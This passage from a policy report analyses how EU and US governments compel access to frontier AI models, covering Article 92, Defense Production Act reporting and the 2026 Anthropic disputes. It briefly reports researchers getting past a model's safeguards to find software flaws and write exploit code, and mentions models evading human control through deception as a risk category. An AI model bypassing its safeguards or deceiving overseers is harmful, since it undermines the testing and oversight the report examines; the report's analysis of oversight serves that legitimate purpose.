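The spokesperson's statement is the best evidence that the Commission has not used Article 92 against OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence about other companies is weaker, because the statement did not cover them and the Commission could have sent an access decision without announcing it. But no company, official or news report has mentioned one. In November, a group of nonprofits, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders asking them to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. Their request suggests that they did not know of any evaluations under way.

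The EU has therefore mainly obtained documents. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered some, OpenAI filed at least one incident report, and both companies have answered formal requests. The only report of an EU body testing their models is the unconfirmed one about ENISA, and any such testing probably had the companies' consent. Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos earlier in the year, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. There is no publicly known case of EU officials, or experts working for them, using compulsory powers to test a general-purpose model.

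### What may be holding the Commission back

The simplest explanation is that little time has passed. The Commission had sent its first questions about the incidents less than three months before Bloomberg's report, and it was still reading the answers. That explanation is less convincing for the systemic risk ground, because the Commission could have used it to demand access to the companies' released models in August.

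Officials may lack the staff to test models. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The counts of 36 and over 40 probably describe much the same group, counted at different times or in different ways. If these employees also have to read replies from dozens of companies and prepare two investigations, they will have less time for testing.

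The office has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers testing AI agents, according to the European Commission. Mätzler notes that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Contractors could run standard tests through an API, so the office would not need many permanent staff for them. The staff shortage is therefore more of a limit on how many models the Commission can test in depth than an obstacle to a first test.

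The AI Office is less prepared for more intrusive work. On November 27 it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work at a company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The European Commission is asking what qualifications these evaluators should have, whether they should see internal-only models and records of incidents, how long they should stay, and what a company may remove from their reports. It is also asking how to resolve disputes if evaluators need to widen their inquiry. The Commission could issue an access decision before it settles these questions, but it would risk demanding access that its evaluators were not ready to use.

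The dispute over internal models gives the Commission another reason to be cautious. Virkkunen said on October 9 that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But if the Commission demanded access to an unreleased model and lost in court, the ruling could also prevent it from demanding access to other unreleased models. The Commission could avoid that risk by starting with a released model, so the dispute does not explain why it has not tested any released models under Article 92.

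US pressure is another possible explanation, though there is little public evidence that it has affected enforcement. Both companies are American, and the Trump administration has opposed much of the EU's approach to technology. Uuk summarizes a Financial Times report that the EU had failed to win Trump over to a global agreement on AI, and hoped for better prospects after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. But that report is about diplomacy, and the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic before the election. The US government might have more influence over what the companies provide voluntarily. It has reportedly already asked US developers to withhold new models from AISI, and a similar request about Europe would leave the Commission more dependent on Article 92.

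## US reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

The United States has no federal law like Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which expressly lets officials demand access to a model for testing. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require developers of the largest models to report on them to the government. The order gave officials no right to test the models, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

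### The power to gather information

The DPA is best known for Title I, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. The power to gather information is in section 705, part of the general provisions in Title VII. It entitles the president to obtain information from "any person," by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The president can:

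- require people and companies to submit reports and keep records;
- inspect their records, premises and property; and
- take sworn testimony from them.

The demand must be made to administer or enforce the DPA, or to study whether US industry can support the national defense. PolicyRisk's *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*, a summary of the section, lists two more conditions. The right officials must first define the purpose of the investigation, and no federal or other responsible agency may already have adequate data.

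Anyone who willfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine would hardly matter to a large AI company, but prison is a more serious threat to the executives who would decide whether to refuse. If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can also ask a federal court to order it to testify or produce documents, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt.

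According to PocketLaw, which reproduces the statute, Section 705 bars officials from disclosing information a company submits if the president considers it confidential or the company has asked them to keep it confidential. The president can lift this protection only by finding that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces up to a year in prison. A company could therefore keep its report on an AI model out of public view by requesting confidentiality, which helps explain why so little is known about what the government received.

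### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models that met the definition were covered even if their developers added safeguards.

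A company cannot be sure a model meets this definition until it has trained and tested the model. The order therefore set thresholds based on computing power, which applied until the Commerce Department defined its own.

| What the duty covered | Threshold in the order |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations of training compute |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |
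| Computing clusters | A capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, in one data center, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

The threshold for models trained on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, was a thousand times lower because these models can be powerful in their field with far less compute than a chatbot needs.

A cluster just large enough to meet the cluster threshold could train a model that reached the general threshold for models in about a month. At full capacity, a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second takes about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, and at 40% the same run would take about 29 days. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip for training AI in 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so a cluster needed about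 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. A company with half as many could still train a model above 10^26 operations in about two months, and would then have to report the model but not the cluster. A company could also stay below the cluster threshold by spreading its chips over several data centers.

Developers had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
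- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them; and
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The wider duty to report clusters applied to anyone who acquired, built or possessed one, including companies that rented out computers and trained no models themselves. They had to disclose each cluster's location and computing power.

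The order directed NIST, part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had not run them had no results to report.

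Biden's order told NIST to write guidelines to help developers test their models before release, and the legal duty was to report the results. News coverage made the duty sound stronger. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, published when Biden signed the order, reported that NIST would set standards for the tests companies "must undertake" before release. The order also told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating whether models could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats, but it did not require developers to submit models for evaluation with those tools.

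Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This provision relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the DPA's limits did not apply to it.

### What the government is known to have received

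The Commerce Department sent its first demands in early 2024. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said on January 26 that the department was using the Defense Production Act for a survey that would require companies to report whenever they trained a new large language model and to share their safety results. Three days later, the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report to the department. The White House did not name the companies or publish the questions.

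Raimondo's description was broader than the order, whose general threshold exempted most new language models. Meta said it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half of the 10^26 that triggered the reporting duty. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 exceeded the threshold, but xAI released it in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. Companies' 2024 reports on general models therefore probably covered mostly plans and training runs in progress. Such reports could still be useful because they would give officials months of warning before a release.

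The biological threshold had a clearer effect. In June 2024, the startup EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model for designing proteins, and said that training it took about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. If the government counted the training data as mainly biological sequences, the company had to report the model. Any report it made is not public.

The most specific official account came in October 2024, when the White House published a list of what it had achieved in the year since the order. The White House said companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. This is the best public evidence that companies complied, but it came from the administration that had created the duty, a few days before an election. The list included no names or numbers, and no example of a report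 that led officials to act.

The public record shows what the order required and that the department carried out a survey, but the only public evidence that companies answered it is the White House's statement that they did. No company is known to have published its answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports contained more than the system cards that developers were already publishing. No refusal or prosecution became public, which suggests that companies either complied or had nothing they were required to report.

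### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required reports "on an ongoing basis" but did not set a schedule. On September 9, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a proposed rule that would make reporting regular. The bureau described its survey from earlier that year as a pilot.

Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then send questions on the subjects listed in the order and on other matters of safety, reliability or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. Officials could therefore have asked about a danger the company had not mentioned.

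The rule would also have explicitly covered planned training runs, which the order left ambiguous. The order asked for reports on planned training, but its interim threshold covered a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read strictly, those words excluded a company's first large model until its training was over. The proposal kept the capacity threshold for clusters but raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

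Like the order, the proposal gave the government no right to test a model, and it let companies decide which red-team tests to run. If a company answered that it had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons and found no serious risk, the bureau could ask how the company had run the test but could not repeat it.

The bureau accepted comments until October 11, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when Trump took office in January 2025.

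### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, as he had promised during the campaign. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy.

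The revocation ended the president's instruction to the Commerce Department and removed the basis for the proposed rule. It did not change section 705, so a president could order a similar survey without going to Congress while the DPA remains in force. NIST's guidance on managing the risks of dual-use models was still a draft when Trump revoked the order, so companies never had to report against a common standard for red-team tests.

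### Whether the DPA covered reports on AI safety

Critics argued that Biden had used a law about defense production to regulate an industry. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, made this argument in detail. The DPA's declared policy is to ensure that the country can produce what its defense requires, and its main powers let the president prioritize contracts and pay for new production capacity, but Biden's order did not aim to increase the supply of anything.

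Mehra also relied on the Act's definition of "national defense," which lists military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and some related activities. She argued that courts should treat a definition written by Congress as complete, so a president cannot add a subject to the list because it seems important. She gave three examples of presidents going too far: Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, Biden's plans for future pandemics, and Biden's use of the Act in 2022 to relieve a shortage of baby formula.

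Part of this argument does not apply to the reporting duty. To show how far the order strayed from national defense, Mehra quoted its aims of labeling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination and job losses, but those passages come from the opening sections on purpose and policy. Section 4.2, the part that invoked the DPA, required reports on biological weapons, hacking and the security of model weights, which are much closer to national defense. Mehra herself accepted that section 705 of the DPA was a plausible legal basis for the duty to disclose.

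Defenders of the order can also point to the definition, which Congress expanded to include critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Act defines such infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems. A model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself could threaten power grids and banks, so a report on its hacking ability is directly relevant to protecting them. In similar language, the order described its aim as ensuring the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense and critical infrastructure, and so presented safety as a matter of supply.

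Defenders could also point out that the Commerce Department had used section 705 for decades to survey companies in industries that the military depends on. In its notice proposing the AI rule, the department presented the reports as a continuation of that work. It argued that makers of military equipment already used AI, so the government needed to know whether the models they might rely on were safe and reliable.

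One earlier survey covered a subject similar to that of the AI reports. In 2011, Bloomberg reported that the department had used the DPA to make AT&T, Verizon and other telecommunications companies disclose the foreign-made equipment in their networks. The department also asked whether they had found unauthorized hardware or had other security incidents. Officials had therefore used the power to look for dangers within an industry as well as to measure how much it could produce. But this does not prove that a court would have approved the practice, particularly if no company challenged it.

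The questions about biological weapons are the hardest to fit into the law. Section 705 allows studies of whether industry can support the national defense. Whether a chatbot could help a terrorist culture a pathogen concerns a threat from the industry's product and has little to do with whether the military can buy what it needs. The government could have argued that defense contractors can't safely use a model with that ability, or that such reports help protect critical infrastructure and prepare for emergencies. These arguments are reasonable but less direct than the one about hacking.

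The quarterly schedule of the proposed reports was a smaller legal problem. Earlier surveys were often one-time studies of an industry, so critics could describe a permanent duty as regulation. But section 705 lets the president act "by regulation" and require both reports and record-keeping, which suggests that Congress expected some duties to continue. Overall, the government had a good case for requiring reports on training runs, clusters and the security of weights, and a weaker one for requiring the results of every safety test. No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order.

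### Whether the same power could have supported testing

Section 705 does not mention testing, and Congress wrote it in 1950 with factories in mind. The closest power it grants is to inspect "property." A company's model weights are arguably its property, and inspecting a machine might reasonably include running it. On this reading, officials could visit a developer's offices and prompt a model at a terminal there.

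A developer could argue that inspecting a model does not include using it, because the statute lists property alongside books, records and premises, which an inspector only looks at. A few prompts might count as inspection, but fine-tuning a copy of the model or running millions of queries on the company's chips would be much harder to describe that way. The government would also need to tie the test to a study of the defense industry or to the administration of the DPA. If the developer refused, the section's court procedure covers testimony and documents, so officials might have to prosecute the company without gaining access to the model.

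The rule against collecting data that an agency already holds could also have caused difficulty, because the US AI Safety Institute was testing some companies' models by agreement. A company whose model the institute had tested could have argued that the government already had adequate data. That argument would have failed if the voluntary test had been too short or had left out the danger in question.

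Officials might have got closer to testing models by requiring a developer to run a particular test, such as a set of questions on dangerous biology, and report the results. The Commerce Department's surveys are a partial precedent because they already made companies compile figures, but running a new experiment is a bigger demand than filling in a form. The developer would still control the test and could run it badly. To reduce that risk, officials could have questioned the engineers under oath, which section 705 clearly allows.

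The section's clearest powers are better suited to finding undisclosed models than to measuring what a known model can do. Officials could inspect a data center and compare its computing records with the training runs the company had reported. The order did not tell the Commerce Department to carry out such inspections, and there is no public sign that the department did so.

The Commerce Department could therefore have argued that the law let it require a single test on a developer's premises, especially for a model with dangerous hacking abilities. A permanent program of compulsory testing before release would have been much more doubtful, since Congress had never approved one and a court would probably expect the statute to authorize it more clearly. The department did not risk compelling tests. While one part of it was collecting reports under the DPA, its AI Safety Institute obtained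 models for testing by asking developers for them.

### The law's expiry date

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains that a 2018 law extended nearly all of its powers to September 30, 2025. Congress missed that deadline during a dispute over government funding. It later extended the DPA in a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on November 12, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025). The temporary powers therefore seem to have lapsed for about six weeks. They had also lapsed in 1990, shortly before the Gulf War.

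By the summer of 2026, the expiry date was September 30 of that year. Congress then moved it to December 11 in another stopgap law, whose text is in the Congressional Record (2026). The House passed the law by 370 votes to 48, and Trump signed it on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

On December 5, 2026, the DPA was still in force but due to expire in six days. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress was likely to pass another temporary funding law, lasting until February or March. That law would extend the DPA only if it included a separate clause to do so, as the September law did. Otherwise, Congress would have to renew the Act in another bill.

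If the DPA lapsed, the power to gather information under section 705 might survive until December 2028, because the section applies while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." But PocketLaw's notes to the section refer readers to the Act's general expiry clause, so a company could argue that section 705 expires with the rest of the Act. The government would have a good answer, because the two extra years would have no effect if the power ended with the Act.

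Both parties have continued to use the DPA for new purposes. In October 2026, the Trump administration announced that it would use the Act to increase fuel production and lower prices (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay published the same month by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticized presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defense to turn the Act into a general tool of economic policy. Critics of Biden's AI order had made much the same complaint. If Congress responds by narrowing the definition when it next renews the Act, the change could also limit what a future president can require AI developers to report.

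## US orders and threats against Anthropic in 2026

Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA) only to collect reports, but in February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use a much stronger part of it to make Anthropic supply its Claude models on the Pentagon's terms. Over the next four months, officials also declared the company a supply-chain risk and used export controls against two of its new models, under laws that, like the DPA, Congress did not write to oversee AI.

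| Date in 2026 | Legal basis | Demand | Outcome | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Title I of the DPA, as a threat | Claude for all lawful uses | Anthropic refused and officials issued no order | None |
| March 3 | Two laws on supply-chain risk | Removal of Claude from defense systems | One court struck down a designation, another upheld a parallel one | None |
| June 12 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Anthropic took both models offline, and officials lifted the controls on June 30 | Promises of wider testing before release and more information sharing |

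### The February ultimatum

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was already a large customer of Anthropic. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

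In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept that language. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it provide Claude without its usage restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, and Hegseth announced the designation the next day. The government never issued a DPA order.

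Hegseth wanted to use Claude more freely. He did not need the DPA to examine the model because his department, as a customer, already tested each new Claude model before putting it into service. The department and its cloud providers gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with people's answers and earlier results. Anthropic did not supervise these tests and could not see the department's prompts. To get similar secrecy, the European Commission would need an access decision ordering the provider to switch off its logs.

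### What Title I allows

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes three powers in Title I:

- Priority orders make a company serve the government before its other customers. The Pentagon could move to the front of the queue for Claude, but it would get the same product as everyone else.
- Compelled contracts make a company accept work that the president finds it capable of doing.
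- Allocation lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for the national defense.

Agencies routinely use priority orders, including for software. The other two powers are largely untested, though the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. The Trump and Biden administrations also used these broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

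A safety agency could in theory use a priority order to buy access to a developer's API and run its tests there, but it would get only the version the developer sells. To get an unreleased model, or one without filters, it would have to show that the law covers products a company does not offer. Whether it does was also the main legal question about Hegseth's threat.

### Same product or new product

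Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied," unless the department directs otherwise. Some agencies believe they can make companies produce things they don't normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly in the Act and did not.

The government would therefore have argued that it wanted the same product on new terms. The court record supports this description, because the two prohibitions existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Deleting them would not have changed the model's weights. The government could then have relied on the allocation power, since "conditions" is broad enough to cover terms of use.

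Anthropic could have argued that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. The same Commerce Department rules let a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale," and Anthropic's terms for the military had always contained both prohibitions. But the department can override this exception too.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so a model without it is a fundamentally different system. This is a good argument against an order to retrain Claude, but a weaker one against the demand in the court record, which was to change the contract.

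In practice, the two demands could have merged. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The military version had fewer restrictions, but it might still have refused to help operate an autonomous weapon, even if the contract permitted it. The Pentagon would then have needed a different model and could no longer have claimed to want the same product.

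Anthropic could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they read a vague law as giving the government vast power. The Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. According to *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026), three justices, short of a majority, found that the doctrine has no exception for emergency or national security laws. An order to one supplier about two contract terms is also much smaller than a worldwide tariff, and the DPA explicitly authorizes the president to direct industry. The doctrine would matter more if the government claimed a general power to redesign AI products.

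Rozenshtein considers the dispute over contract terms close but thinks the allocation language favors the government. That seems right, provided the Pentagon had asked only for the two clauses to be deleted.

### Retraining and free speech

An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the DPA's definition of services includes the development of critical technology, and the government could have argued that this covers retraining. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one such request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The government would have had a better case against Anthropic, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts fill procedural gaps, whereas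 the DPA gives the president power to compel production.

The company could also have argued that forced retraining is compelled speech. On this view, a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model to favor some values over others, so an order to retrain the model not to object to mass surveillance would force the developer to express a view it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic choices about content are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes. The government could reply that a version used only inside the military would not convey any message from Anthropic to the public. No court has decided the question for AI models.

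The Pentagon might have tried to avoid the speech problem by demanding the right to fine-tune Claude, so that its own contractors would do the retraining. It would still have had to show that Anthropic already offered that right, or that the Act covers services a company does not offer.

Anthropic would have faced these uncertainties under time pressure. Refusing a DPA order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expected the company to comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order. The threat therefore put pressure on Anthropic even though nobody knew whether it was lawful, but it did not succeed in this case.

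### The supply-chain designation

Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers. Officials had publicly used such powers only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, according to Endrias and Rozenshtein. Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are military contractors and provide the computers Anthropic depends on, so that ban could have stopped Anthropic from operating.

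Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that no law authorized the wider ban on business with contractors. The government had warned of hidden flaws in Claude, but its record did not explain why the Pentagon's pre-deployment tests would fail to find them. Judge Lin also noted that a DPA order would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before Hegseth called it a threat.

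The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that using Claude in defense systems posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

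On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

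If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a developer for insisting on limits in its contract. Officials could probably use the same reasoning against a developer that refused to let them test a model, since a buyer has a security reason to reject software it cannot check. But exclusion affects only companies that want defense business, directly or through contractors, and it gives officials no access to the model.

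The designation meant that the Pentagon had to start removing Claude from its systems, so it lost access it already had. Other parts of the government continued to cooperate with Anthropic. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, its most capable model, and then gave government partners access to it by agreement, while the Pentagon was in court defending its decision to exclude the company. News reports cited in Judge Lin's order stated that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos.

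### The export directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was intended for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use either model. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

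The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties." Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

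Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

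Anthropic stated that US officials and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, officials withdrew a model they had tested and cleared, after an outside company reported a weakness that the tests had missed or that the testers had not considered serious.

### Whether export law covers use of a model over the internet

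The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world.

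Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The 2018 Act authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

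Both grounds are open to challenge. People who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive its weights. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think it lacks that power now. The rule on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, so it is a poor basis for restricting a Canadian engineer.

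The government could have answered that a model that writes working attack code on request gives the user the technology the law is meant to control. That argument fits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked most such requests. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the department withdrew the controls within weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

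### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it again. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) described the June 30 letter for Reuters, which had seen a copy. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, gave more detail on the company's commitments.

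| Subject | Lutnick's letter, as reported | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Give designated agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards |
| Information | Report malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them |
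| Safeguards | Look for security risks and address them | Share new safeguards so that officials can test them |
| Staff and computers | Nothing reported | Assign staff to help government testers and provide "a significant compute allocation" |

The published accounts of the letter mention protocols and standards but no specific right to test models. The promise of access before release comes from Anthropic's announcement and covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic did not say who decides whether a model qualifies. The announcement also sets no minimum testing period and does not mention fine-tuning or access to weights.

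During the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. CAISI's own findings would be better evidence, but only Anthropic has described them.

Lutnick kept the option of requiring a license again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments." Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. It is also unclear whether "its commitments" includes the detailed promises in Anthropic's announcement, so the company would be taking a risk if it assumed they were excluded.

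### Whether pressure produced the access

Export law let Lutnick stop Anthropic from selling its newest products, at least until a court intervened, but it did not let him order the company to submit its next model for testing. He could still offer to lift the controls in return for promises he had no power to demand. The timing suggests such an exchange, since Anthropic announced its commitments on the day the controls ended. Lutnick also made keeping the controls lifted partly conditional on Anthropic honoring those commitments.

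But Anthropic had been giving the government access long before June. Its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute dated from 2024, and it had submitted Fable 5 for testing before release. It had also spent ten weeks helping officials with the approach behind the June executive order on voluntary testing. The company described its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Without the pressure, it would probably still have offered early access to its next model. The pressure more plausibly explains the additions, such as the computing power and dedicated staff. The pressure also made the arrangement harder to abandon.

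Anthropic had resisted Hegseth in February, partly because he demanded something different. It considered the two prohibitions essential to its purpose, whereas it had long supported government testing. On the day of the June order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. Threats are likely to succeed when a developer is already partly willing to do what an official demands, so such a success is weak evidence that threats would work on a developer that objects to testing.

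Speed also affected how the disputes ended. Anthropic got a court to block the government's measures within a month of the designation, before they could do most of their damage. It told the court that reinstating them could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The export directive cut off every customer from Anthropic's newest models within hours, and the company settled after 18 days without going to court. The directive's legal basis was doubtful, but a lawsuit might have taken longer than the company was willing to keep its products offline.

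Access obtained in this way lacks most of the parts of a compulsory power described earlier. There is an addressee, Anthropic, and a severe penalty, but no public definition of which models it must submit, what officials may do with them or for how long. No court has a defined role in reviewing requests. The arrangement also binds only Anthropic. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, on the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, suggests that competitors noticed, but they made no similar public promises about testing.

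Using the threat this way may also weaken developers' reason to cooperate. Anthropic let officials test Fable 5, reportedly received their approval, and lost the model three days after launch. Other developers could conclude that submitting a model early does little to protect them, or that refusing would have left a company even worse off.

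## Bills and state laws that would compel access in the United States

Neither the Defense Production Act nor export control law clearly entitles US officials to test a developer's model. Several bills in Congress would give them that right or make developers submit to outside evaluators. California and New York have passed laws on the most capable models, but these mainly require developers to produce documents.

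### What officials could demand under the federal bills

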